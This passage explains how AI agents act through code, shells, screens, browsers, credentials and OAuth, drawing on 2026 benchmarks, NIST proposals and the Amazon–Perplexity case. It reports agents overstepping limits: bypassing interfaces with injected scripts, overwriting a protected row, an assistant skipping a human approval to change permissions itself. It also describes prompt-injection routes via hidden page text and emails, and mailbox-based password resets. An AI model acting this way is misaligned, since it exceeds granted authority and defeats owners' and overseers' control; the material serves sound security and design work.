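The fare program would work for next month's trip if the agent changed the dates. An agent with a permanent folder can save the program, add a note on how to use it and run it again later. Developers often call these saved programs and notes "skills".

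Mak and colleagues tested whether agents do better when they can save tools and reuse them. They gave agents a shell and a folder that persisted between tasks, and encouraged them to build reusable tools. Across 654 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 together made 75 tools and reused 42 of them in later tasks. The agents did not score detectably higher than they did with a shell and no folder, and they usually used more tokens. GPT-5.5's saved tools failed somewhat more often than the code it wrote from scratch.

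Whether an agent should save a program for reuse may depend on the work. Mak and colleagues mention Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent that writes its own tools and reached the top of a standard ranking for software repair. If every task needs the same awkward operation, a tool for it should be worth saving. But rewriting 15 lines takes a strong model very little work, and new code fits the specific task. A saved program also keeps its mistakes, so the fare program would go on dropping early trains from every trip until somebody noticed.

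Companies can keep such programs in a shared library and restrict what they do. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) describes a format in which a saved program may combine calls to approved tools but can't open files or make network connections of its own. The system stops the program after 30 seconds by default, limits the number of calls and logs each one. It also marks library files that contain code so that reviewers can look at them more closely. Dunkel, who works for a cloud company, doesn't claim that these restrictions would hold against a determined attacker.

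### How well agents write software

Current models can easily write a short script like the fare program. Changing a large existing program is harder. The experiment by Yang and colleagues, which gives a rough measure of this difficulty, included 100 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. In each task, the agent receives a description of the problem and a copy of the code. After it finishes, the researchers run tests it hasn't seen.

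Of the 100 tasks, Claude Code solved the same 49 in at least two of three attempts with every tool set, and Codex did so for 42. Outcomes differed between tool sets on only nine tasks per agent, so each agent solved about half of the tasks whichever tools it had. Results also varied between runs. Claude Code's nine runs did not all end the same way on 26 tasks.

The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and newer models are likely to do better. The tasks are all in Python and come from well-known public projects, so a model may have seen some of the solutions in training. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that the code is secure or easy to maintain. Scores depend heavily on the selection of tasks and the rules. Yang and colleagues deleted each project's history from the agent's copy so that the agent couldn't look up how the real developers had fixed the problem. They note that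 mini-SWE-agent, which uses a single command line, scores above 74% on a different selection of SWE-bench tasks.

Results were similar in the simulated company, where 174 tasks combined programming with office work such as finding documents and messaging colleagues. With a shell, Opus 4.8 fully completed 50.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 47.7%.

### The execution environment

When an agent runs code, what the code can do depends on where it runs. Four features of the environment matter most:

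- Files: a program can usually read whatever the user account it runs under can read. In a fresh container, that may be an empty folder. On an employee's laptop, it may be years of documents.
- Network: with an open connection, a program can download data, send requests to any service that accepts them and upload files. Administrators can block all connections or allow only certain addresses.
- Installed programs: a browser, a database client or a mail program may already be logged in, in which case a command can use it without asking for a password. If installation is possible, an agent with a network connection can also add programs.
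- Stored credentials: passwords, keys and tokens often sit in configuration files or in environment variables, which are named values that programs can read while they run.

The fare program needs only Python and a way to call the fare tool. It doesn't need any other network connection, personal files or a password, and with programmatic tool calling it can run in a container that has none of these, because the fare service's credential stays with the programmer's application.

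Environments differ considerably between published experiments. Yang and colleagues gave each run a fresh configuration folder containing only the credentials and settings it needed, and discarded whatever the agent had written after each run. Inside that environment, they turned off the agents' permission prompts and built-in restrictions, so no person had to approve anything. Rai ran code as a process with limits on its use of the machine, and points out that this is not a container. Limits on memory or running time don't by themselves stop a program from accessing files or the network.

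### A shell in place of a list of tools

With a shell, an agent can use everything in its environment, and this turns out to matter more for its performance than whether it writes code or JSON. Mak and colleagues compared direct calls to a fixed list of tools, programs restricted to the same list, and a shell with no list. These are Opus 4.8's results in the simulated company, where the list had 60 tools:

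| Way of acting | Average score | Tasks fully completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 44.9% | 24.1% | $1.20 |
| Programs limited to the list | 52.9% | 29.9% | $0.64 |
| Shell | 69.4% | 50.6% | $0.37 |

For GPT-5.5, and for both models on the banking, consulting and law tasks, programs limited to the list of tools did about as well as direct calls or slightly worse. The shell did better than both every time, though by much less on the professional tasks. Most of its advantage therefore probably came from being able to do more things. Developers' heavy training of their models on shell commands may also have helped. The benchmark came without a list of tools, so the researchers wrote their own, and a better list might have narrowed the gap.

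Bechard and colleagues, who work for the software company ServiceNow, tested agents with existing MCP servers and found that missing tools can make them fail. Agents limited to the 83 tools for ServiceNow's own platform completed 11.5% to 18.5% of 330 tasks there, depending on the model, while agents with a command line completed 73.6% to 79.1%. On the iPad Pro order, the agent with the 83 tools found the product but had no tool for ordering it, so it created a support ticket instead and failed the task. The command-line agent sent the order straight to the platform.

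A few general tools worked better than a long list. For ERPNext, a program for running a business, the agent had only seven tools, but they could create, read, change or delete any type of record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a success rate of 55.6% with these tools and 67.6% with the command line. The command line is more general still, since this one tool can run any program on the machine.

Suppose the trip agent has tools for the calendar and for fares, plus a shell, and nobody has given it a tool for email. Its environment has a network connection, and an earlier project left the password for the employee's mailbox in an environment variable. The agent can then send mail with a few lines of Python:

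```python
import os, smtplib
from email.message import EmailMessage

mail = EmailMessage()
mail["From"] = "employee@example.com"
mail["To"] = "hotel@example.com"
mail["Subject"] = "Late arrival on 3 November"
mail.set_content("I expect to arrive at about 23:00.")

with smtplib.SMTP_SSL("mail.example.com") as server:
    server.login("employee@example.com", os.environ["MAIL_PASSWORD"])
    server.send_message(mail)
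```

The hotel receives the same message an email tool would have sent. With other programs and credentials, the same shell could replace tools that edit files, query databases or publish web pages.

The shell doesn't create any permissions. The mail server would refuse the login without the password, and the program couldn't contact the server without the network connection. But someone who checked the agent's access by reading its list of tools would wrongly conclude that it couldn't send email, and deleting an email tool from the list wouldn't stop it. To prevent the message, an administrator would have to remove the password or block the connection.

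The gap can be wide even for services on the list. Dunkel cites an analysis of 116 official MCP servers in which the median server offered only 19% of the operations its underlying service supports. If the credential for such a service is stored where the agent's code runs, that code can bypass the MCP server and request any other operation the credential permits.

Mak and colleagues recommend giving an agent a shell where an organisation can isolate the code, and limiting its programs to a list of tools where security or compliance rules require such a list. Isolation is incomplete unless it covers credentials and connections as well as files. Code running in a container with a mailbox password and an open network connection can still access an employee's mailbox, even though the container protects the laptop.

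## Using a computer through its screen and browser

The agent still has to book a hotel room for the trip. The hotel's site has no programming interface, so the agent has to use its pages as the employee would, by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. This is called computer use, and an agent that does it only inside a web browser is called a browser agent.

### Screenshot in, click out

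Computer use follows the same loop as any other tool, except that the result is usually a picture. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task. The model outputs a call that describes an action, such as a click at a point measured in pixels from the top left corner:

```json
{"action": "click", "x": 742, "y": 518}
```

The harness performs the click, waits briefly for the page to react and sends the model a new screenshot. It can also type text, press keys, scroll, drag or wait. In *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, the harness pauses for three seconds after every action. The model therefore works from a series of screenshots taken several seconds apart.

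Some harnesses speed this up by accepting several actions at once. The agent in Aggarwal and Welleck's *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) can send up to 16 inputs before the next screenshot. This suits a form with boxes for a name, an address and a phone number, because the page should not change between inputs. But if a pop-up opens after the second of 16 inputs, the other 14 may go to the wrong place.

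Screenshots also fill up the conversation. Aggarwal and Welleck's harness deletes the oldest ten whenever the total reaches twenty, but keeps the conversation's text. A room price shown in a deleted screenshot is lost unless the model has written it down.

### Pixels and page elements

The harness can send a text version of the page instead of the screenshot, or alongside it. Browsers and operating systems already produce one, the accessibility tree, for software that reads pages aloud to blind users. It lists the elements on the page with their type, name and state. For the hotel's room page, part of it might look like this:

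```text
heading "Rooms for 3 November, 1 night"
radio   "Standard room, 171 euros"   selected
radio   "Quiet room, 193 euros"
checkbox "Breakfast, 16 euros"       ticked
button  "Continue"
button
```

With this input, the model can name the element to click, and the browser locates it. The text also includes options further down the page, which a screenshot doesn't show until the agent scrolls.

The last button is obviously a cross that closes an advertisement when seen on the screen, but it has no name because the site's programmer drew the cross as a picture and didn't label it. The tree also tends to miss whatever a page draws as an image, such as the hotel's position on a map, and it may not show that one element covers another. It can contain text that the page hides from human readers, and an attacker can easily put a prompt injection there.

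A screenshot has none of these gaps, but the model has to find the right spot on it. According to Aggarwal and Welleck, models were bad at this two years ago, so harnesses drew numbered marks over the buttons or used a separate model to locate them. Current models write the coordinates as ordinary text. OpenAI reports in its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the new model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on screenshots, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

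### Booking the hotel

The agent opens the hotel's site and clicks the date field. A calendar appears for October. The agent clicks the arrow for the next month, checks that the new screenshot shows November, and clicks the 3rd and then the 4th. The results page lists two rooms. The agent selects the quiet one at 193 euros and scrolls down to check the total, which is 209 euros because the site has already ticked the breakfast box. It clears the box, checks that the total has dropped to 193, fills in the employee's name and email address, and arrives at the payment page.

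That takes perhaps 20 actions. With a programming interface, the agent could have booked the room in one call that gave two dates and a room type. Each extra action is another chance to make a mistake. If the agent had clicked the 3rd without checking the month, it would have booked a room in October, and every later page would have looked normal.

Yuan and colleagues built a very similar task. A user travelling to Paris asks the agent to open a hotel's booking page and select a suite, and will enter the personal details themselves. The agent first has to close a pop-up offer with a countdown, which drifts across the search results. In the run they describe, the model found the close button in each screenshot, but the pop-up had moved by the time the click arrived. If a pop-up drifts 40 pixels a second and the model takes five seconds to respond, the click misses by 200 pixels.

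The researchers think this delay is built into agents that work from screenshots, and argue that more reasoning can't make up for it. That seems right for clicks at fixed coordinates. But Claude Opus 4.7 got past the offer in one of their runs, and a click addressed to a page element should hit a moving button if the element can be identified in the tree.

### How well it works now

Agents have caught up with people on short tasks. Tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark typically take a person about two minutes. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had scored 78.0% and 78.7%, above the reported human baseline, according to *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026). In August, Claude Fable 5 had a score of 86.0% on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), without using an accessibility tree or writing code.

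OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and most involve several applications, including working copies of email, banking and chat services. In one task, the agent has to file an employee's expense claim for a conference and a talk. It must read the company's travel policy, find receipts in a mailbox, check the amounts against a bank account, look up the employee's number in an old claim, attach documents and submit the new claim. One agent took 493 steps and submitted the claim, but it got the location for the daily allowance wrong and left out some images, so it earned 76% of the credit.

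When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Full completion requires an agent to pass every checkpoint in a task, and tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September, but that is a partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed, and it covers only the tasks that work without an internet connection.

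Partial scores can be compared with each other, with some care. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on the full set in June. OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% on the offline set, so Astra's lead over it is small.

Full completion has also risen since June. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard had Opus 5 in first place, with 44.33% of tasks fully completed and a partial score of 77.67%. These two numbers imply that the agent got about 60% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete:

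(77.67 − 44.33) / (1 − 0.4433) ≈ 60

The 44.33% is uncertain, because Snorkel, which helped to build the benchmark, lists another run of the same model at the same setting with 31.43%. Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, warns that the benchmark's June and August releases have different tasks and grading, which may explain some of the gap. It also lists a claim by Anthropic of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks and grading that Anthropic had modified. The best agents therefore seem to complete between 30% and 45% of these tasks. Astra may well be in that range too, since the run on Snorkel's list closest to it in partial score had 73.11% and completed a third of the tasks.

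### Common failures

In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, agents often failed long tasks because they lost track of a condition in the request, missed a message that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted their work without checking it. Few failures came from poor basic control of the screen. In one task, a manager changes the rules for a purchase order by chat while the agent is filling it in, and agents tended to carry on with the old rules. Detecting and repairing their own errors made up less than 7% of what the agents did.

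For the trip, the equivalent would be an agent that books the room correctly but misses an email from ten minutes earlier that moved the meeting to the 17th.

Agents still make some errors when clicking. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) breaks more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals and grades each one. Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Failures across models included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current goal. An agent can evidently reach the right final state after some aimless clicking. Stray clicks matter more on a live booking site than in a test, because they can reserve a room.

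### The same task through a screen and through a programming interface

The cleanest comparison comes from Aggarwal and Welleck. They gave the same model the same information and the same operations in two forms, once as buttons on a screen and once as calls to a programming interface (API). These are the scores, each out of 100 on that task's own measure:

| Task | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate a 3D scene to a described place | 83.9 | 85.2 |
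| Find a place by asking a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Mark an object's part in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Mark described objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The scores differ by at most four points, in both directions, so a current model seems to lose little by working through a screen. But the researchers built the screens themselves and had no reason to include offers that move across the screen or breakfast options ticked in advance. They also point out that efficiency may differ even when scores don't.

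In practice the two forms rarely offer the same operations, so the outcome depends on which operations are missing. *MCPWorld* (2025) tested agents on the same tasks and found success rates of 70.65% with the screen only, 53.23% with MCP tools only, and 75.12% with both. As tasks became more complex, however, the success rate fell by 54.85% for screen-only agents and by 23.01% for tool-only agents. *GUI vs. CLI* similarly reports that agents using a command line with a set of prepared skills mostly fall behind when the skills don't cover the task, while screen agents have trouble staying reliable over a long workflow.

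*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compared command-line agents with screen agents on phones. The command-line agents beat the screen agents by 27 to 47 percentage points and needed about half as many steps, 10.7 on average. However, the researchers picked the 45 tasks to suit the command line, with a lot of filtering and adding up across many items. The screen agents also ran on fairly small models, while at least one command-line agent used GPT-5.3 Codex. The step count is easier to believe than the size of the lead, since one command can replace a long series of taps.

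Evidence on cost is less direct. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, 49.5% and 48.9%. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and programming interfaces, compared with only about 37% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 needed 150 tool calls per task and cost $25.50, while Opus 4.7 needed 597 calls and cost $33.60. The models also differ in price and many other ways, so the way they worked can't explain the whole difference in cost. Bypassing the screen also led to an error in the purchase-order task, where GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row.

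For the trip, it makes sense to use a programming interface wherever one exists and covers the job, and the screen for the hotel.

### What a logged-in browser gives access to

A programming interface exposes a list of operations, and an administrator can read the list. A browser has no such list. When the employee signs in to a site, the site typically gives the browser a cookie, a string that the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats those requests as the employee's until the session ends. A click by the agent produces the same request as a click by the employee. (Services can also issue tokens with narrower permissions to a program, but a browser session doesn't work that way.)

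An agent in that browser therefore has all the employee's permissions on every site where a session is open. The conference claim in OSWorld 2.0 begins with the mailbox, the bank account and the expense system open in three tabs, and the agent moves between them without entering a password.

Suppose the employee asks the agent only to read one message, the hotel's confirmation. The agent could do this with a tool that returns a single message and a credential that permits nothing else, or through a browser in which the employee is signed in:

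| Action | Single-message tool | Signed-in browser |
|---|---|---|
| Read the confirmation | Yes | Yes |
| Search and read all other mail | No | Yes |
| Send or delete messages | No | Yes |
| Forward all future mail to another address | No | Yes, unless the service asks for the password again |
| Use the bank or expense system | No | Yes, if a session is open there |

The request and the model are the same in both cases. Even an agent that does exactly what the employee asked receives more information through the browser, because a screenshot of the inbox shows the senders and subjects of other messages. Opening the confirmation also usually marks it as read, which changes the mailbox.

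The contrast is sometimes weaker. Some sets of tools are broad too, like the seven for ERPNext that Bechard and colleagues tested, and a browser can be signed in to an account with few rights.

Telling an agent where to click doesn't reduce its access either. Yuan and colleagues examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of them, often after running into an obstacle. In about 14%, they extracted information that an application hides from its users. GPT-5.5 passed a test based on Chrome's dinosaur game by inserting a script into the page that read the screen and pressed the keys. The same technique is riskier in a signed-in mail page, where a script can usually send requests with the employee's session attached.

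Better-behaved models make misuse less likely, but they would have the same permissions in the employee's browser as worse-behaved ones. On OpenAI's own safety test for computer use, which uses tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, Astra had a failure rate of 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some products add a check just before the agent acts. According to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Google lets business customers require a user's confirmation before sensitive or irreversible actions, and also recommends strict access controls. The confirmation is optional, and it depends on the system recognising which actions are sensitive.

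A separate browser profile has its own cookies, so an agent using it can't get into accounts the employee is signed in to in another profile. If the hotel accepts bookings without an account, the agent can make the reservation in a profile that isn't signed in to anything. To read the confirmation email, the agent could use a profile signed in only to the mail service, which would keep it out of the bank account but still give it access to the whole mailbox. If the employee pasted the message into the request instead, the agent would need no access to the mailbox.

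## Acting through accounts

The trip agent needs a calendar and a mailbox, which both belong to accounts. With each request, the calendar service receives an operation, such as creating an entry on 3 November, and a credential, but not the conversation that led to the request. The service then makes two checks.

To authenticate a request, the service checks that the credential is genuine and still valid, and looks up the account it belongs to. To authorize the request, it compares the operation with that account's permissions. An employee may have permission to change their own calendar but only to read a colleague's. Web services usually return a 401 code when authentication fails and a 403 when authorization fails, so a harness can determine whether the agent lacks a valid credential or the necessary permission.

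Neither check covers the reason for a request. If the credential permits deleting entries, the service will delete one whether the employee wanted it deleted, the model misread a date, or a prompt injection caused the call. Surapani and colleagues argue that, at every call, someone should also establish whose authority the agent is using, for what task, and who passed that authority on. Some kinds of credential make this much easier than others.

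### Five ways to hold an account

| What the agent holds | What it can do | How to revoke it | What the service's log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's password or signed-in session | Nearly everything the employee can do there | Change the password and end all open sessions, including the employee's own | The employee |
| A long-lived key | Whatever the key permits, often the whole programming interface | Delete the key and replace it in every program that uses it | The key, whoever used it |
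| A shared service account | Everything that any program using the account needs | Disable the account, which stops all those programs | The service account |
| A delegated token | The operations the employee approved, within the employee's own rights | Withdraw the approval for this one application | The employee and the application |
| An identity of its own | Whatever an administrator has assigned to this agent | Disable this agent | The agent |

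Services differ in how much they log, so the last column shows what each credential makes possible.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords. Logs then record the agent's actions as the person's. The same problem arises when an agent runs under an employee's user account on a laptop. If the agent deletes a file, the log attributes the deletion to the employee. Such a log is of little use in finance and health care, where organisations may have to prove who approved a transaction.

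Keys are popular because they are the quickest way to get an agent working. A key doesn't identify who is using it, so anyone who copies it can use it. Some services let an administrator limit a key to certain operations, so NIST's description of keys as broad and unscoped is slightly too general. The more common problem is that people leave keys in configuration files and logs and forget about them.

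If agents share a service account, a company can't stop one without stopping the others. Microsoft warns that sharing secrets among agents makes revoking access slow and incomplete. It recommends giving each agent a lasting identity, a named human owner and temporary permissions.

Giving an agent its own identity makes it visible but doesn't limit what it can do. In a pattern Microsoft describes as common, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the work looks harmless. When the agent later has to fix the problems it finds, the team adds write permission, again more broadly than intended, and nobody goes back to narrow the role.

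### Connecting the calendar with OAuth

OAuth is the standard method for issuing delegated tokens. It lets the employee give the trip agent access to the calendar without telling it the password:

1. Request: the employee clicks "Connect calendar" in the agent's application. The application sends the browser to the calendar provider's sign-in page, along with the application's name and the scope it wants. A scope is a label for a group of permissions, here `calendar.read`.
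2. Consent: the employee signs in on the provider's page. The provider then displays something like "Trip Agent wants to view your calendar" and offers a button to allow or refuse.
3. Code: if the employee allows it, the provider sends the browser back to the application with a code that works once and for a short time.
4. Token: the application sends the code to the provider directly and receives an access token. It also proves that it is the application that began the process, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
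5. Use: the harness attaches the token to each calendar request. The calendar service checks that the token is genuine, that it hasn't expired and that its scope covers the operation.

Before the agent could enter the trip in the calendar, the application would have to go back to the employee for a wider scope.

Access tokens often expire after about an hour, which limits the use of a stolen one. But the provider may also issue a refresh token, which the harness can use to get new access tokens without asking the employee again. The employee might connect the calendar for one trip in November and find the agent still reading it in March. The access then ends only when the employee withdraws approval or the refresh token expires. Even after a withdrawal, some services accept existing access tokens until they expire.

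Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can use. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a secret key that stays with the application. The application signs every request with that key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

The consent step relies on a person clicking the button. An agent that operates the employee's browser can reach the same page and click "Allow" itself. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, writes in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* that the record of an approval means nothing if an agent can press its own approve button. For risky requests, he recommends a confirmation the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint.

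### Naming the agent and the action

An ordinary OAuth token identifies the employee and the application. If the application runs several agents, or one agent passes work to another, the calendar's log doesn't show which of them made a request. Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, can add this. The agent sends the provider two credentials, the employee's token and its own, and receives a new token that names both. The readable part of such a token might be:

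```json
{
  "sub": "employee-4821",
  "act": {"sub": "trip-agent"},
  "aud": "calendar",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": 1792490400
}
```

The `sub` field names the person whose rights apply, and `act` names the agent that is acting. `aud` names the only service that should accept the token. `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:00 UTC on 20 October 2026. If the trip agent hands the work to a second agent, another exchange can add that agent's name inside `act`, so the token records both agents. The standard also permits an exchange whose result names only the employee, so using token exchange doesn't guarantee that the log will identify the agent.

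The scope is still coarse. To put the trip in the calendar, the agent might need `calendar.write`, which would usually let it change or delete every other appointment too. With a rich authorization request, the application describes the particular operation it wants:

```json
{
  "type": "calendar_entry",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "employee-4821/work",
  "start": "2026-11-03",
  "end": "2026-11-04"
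}
```

The employee can then use the consent page to approve one entry on two days, and the calendar service can reject anything else. This works only if the service has defined such a request type and enforces it. Somebody also has to know the operation in advance, which is easy for a calendar entry but harder for a search through a mailbox.

Vuppala's design also makes each approval usable only once. If the connection drops after the agent has submitted a request, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. For a hotel booking, the same rule would prevent a double reservation.

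Neither extension specifies what the employee is allowed to delegate. An employer might let staff give an agent access to their calendars but not their mailboxes, and the provider has to apply that rule separately.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

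An office assistant can make the same mistake. Suppose a company runs one assistant for all its staff, using a service account that can read every calendar in full. One employee has a private appointment on 5 November. A colleague, who can see only that the employee is busy that day, asks the assistant why, and it replies that the employee will be at the hospital. The calendar service worked correctly, because it authenticated the service account and that account is allowed to read the entry. The log shows only a routine calendar read by the assistant and doesn't mention the colleague.

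According to Biometric Update, Vuppala's team saw a related case in testing. Its assistant was supposed to file access requests for a person to approve. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and within seconds tried to change the permissions itself. This is a single anecdote, but nobody had attacked the system or told the assistant to do this.

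Token exchange would help in the hospital case. If the assistant had to call the calendar with a token naming the colleague, the calendar would apply the colleague's permissions and return only "busy". For the dashboard, Vuppala's solution is to keep the permission to change access in a separate service whose credential the assistant never receives. The application then refuses any attempt by the assistant to change access, whatever prompted it.

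Delegated tokens don't solve prompt injection, which Surapani and colleagues treat as another form of the confused deputy. A stranger who emails the employee has no rights to the employee's calendar, but if the agent reads the email and follows an instruction in it, the agent acts with the employee's rights. The token correctly identifies the employee and the trip agent, but the log doesn't show the stranger's involvement. A narrow token does limit what the stranger can achieve.

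### What MCP requires and what NIST proposes

According to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), MCP authorizes agents mainly through OAuth, following the draft of version 2.1. However, the 2025 versions of the MCP specification left authorization optional and required neither token exchange nor rich authorization requests. An agent could therefore comply with MCP while holding a token that gave access to the employee's entire calendar.

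NIST points out that an MCP server could request a password when it prompts the user for more information during a call. The arrangement in the first row of the table would then apply to the agent again. The protocol includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way.

NIST published its first proposal on agent identity, a paper by Booth and colleagues, in February 2026. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents inside organisations that control both the agents and the systems they use. The project would cover how to tell agents from people, grant agents rights with OAuth and its extensions, link each agent to the user it acts for, log what it does, and track where its prompts and data came from. The paper defers work on agents from untrusted outside sources.

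The August post takes a firmer position, arguing that every agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. It describes existing standards as good enough to start with for agents within a company. One, SPIFFE, issues cryptographic identities to running programs, so nobody has to store a permanent password for each program. Its conclusions about consumers' agents are less certain. A shop has no control over the identity of a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer, especially if the agent has the customer's password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, is working on credentials that would link an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

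On 27 October, Booth (2026) and three co-authors published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should be traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. The component that determines what an agent may do should be separate from the model that determines what it tries to do. The agent also shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. Biometric Update reports that NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles, and that it considers several of them necessary in combination to guard against the confused deputy problem.

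These proposals have had little practical effect so far. The February paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST plans a practice guide with worked examples. In mid-November 2026, the project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as collecting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) In September, NIST (2026) issued related final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, but they aren't specific to agents.

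### The user's consent and the service's

The employee has agreed to let the agent act, but the service may not have. With OAuth, the calendar provider registers the application, chooses which scopes to offer and can cut the application off. An agent in the employee's browser can act without the service setting any of this up, and the service may not be able to tell that an agent is there.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. The user's browser then sends the requests to Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the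 store. Perplexity declined to add a label to the browser's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

Amazon relied mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. It argued that Perplexity had covertly entered customers' accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Amazon also said Comet failed to disclose when an agent was shopping and sent sensitive data to Perplexity. Perplexity replied that Congress had meant the law for something like breaking and entering, and that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of it. Perplexity also said Amazon sued because agents don't look at its advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

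Amazon had a useful precedent in Facebook's lawsuit against Power Ventures, a company whose users had voluntarily shared their Facebook logins with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the 2016 ruling, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could revoke the company's access anyway. On that reasoning, the user's consent isn't enough once the service has refused access.

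In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges considered the assistant a tool, not a person. They concluded that the user had accessed the site, because the user's browser communicated with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals for using an AI browser. The digital-rights group EFF, which had supported Perplexity in court, said the ruling was correct both legally and technically.

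Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision concerned only the temporary ban, so it didn't end the lawsuit.

The ruling depends on where the requests came from, so the result might differ for agents that use a browser on the developer's own servers, as some do. Amazon can also still restrict agents through its terms of service, which could shift the legal risk to customers. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether Amazon could now sue users, since the court has held that they are the ones accessing the site. In the trip example,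 the employee's permission to use the hotel's site doesn't mean the hotel accepts bookings by agents. If the hotel's terms forbid them, the employee may be the one in breach.

### What a mailbox adds

Access to a mailbox can also let an agent into accounts that nobody connected to the agent. Many sites let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, and accept the ability to open that link as proof of identity.

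Suppose the trip agent has a browser that isn't signed in to anything and a token that only lets it read the employee's mail. The employee's account with a train operator has a saved card and several future bookings. The agent can request a password reset on the operator's site, find the message, open the link and set a new password. It can then sign in and cancel a journey or buy a ticket, even though its mail token is read-only. The operator's log records an ordinary reset by the employee. The same method works on sites that send sign-in codes by email, and there the agent doesn't need to change a password.

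An outside attacker could also request a reset for the employee's account, then send the employee an email with a hidden instruction to forward the operator's latest message. If the agent obeys and has any way to send text out, the attacker receives the reset link.

Reading the mailbox isn't enough to get into every account. A site may also require a code from the employee's phone or a passkey, which is a sign-in key stored on a device, and banks often ask for more than an email link.

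The employee can avoid most of the risk by giving the agent a separate email address for the trip, with no other accounts linked to it, and having the hotel send its confirmation there. A mail tool that returns only messages from the hotel would also work, provided the filter runs outside the model and the agent has no credential that gives it broader access to the mailbox.

Revoking the mail token after the agent misuses it doesn't undo the password resets. If the agent has set a new password at the train operator, that password keeps working, and the employee has to find and recover each affected account separately.

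## Spending money

The trip agent has found a fare of 189 euros and a room at 193 euros, and now has to pay for both. The employee can delete a wrong calendar entry in seconds, but the payment method they gave the agent determines whether they can undo a wrong payment and how large it can be.

### Four kinds of permission to spend

- Preparing a purchase: the agent chooses the items and fills in the forms, and a person approves the payment.
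- Paying within limits: the agent pays without asking, up to a set amount and perhaps only at certain shops or until a certain date.
- Holding a balance: someone loads money into an account from which the agent pays. VentureBeat describes one such service, Skyfire, which lets users fund an agent's account and cap its spending.
- Trading or transferring freely: the agent can send money to anyone, or buy and sell assets, until the account is empty.

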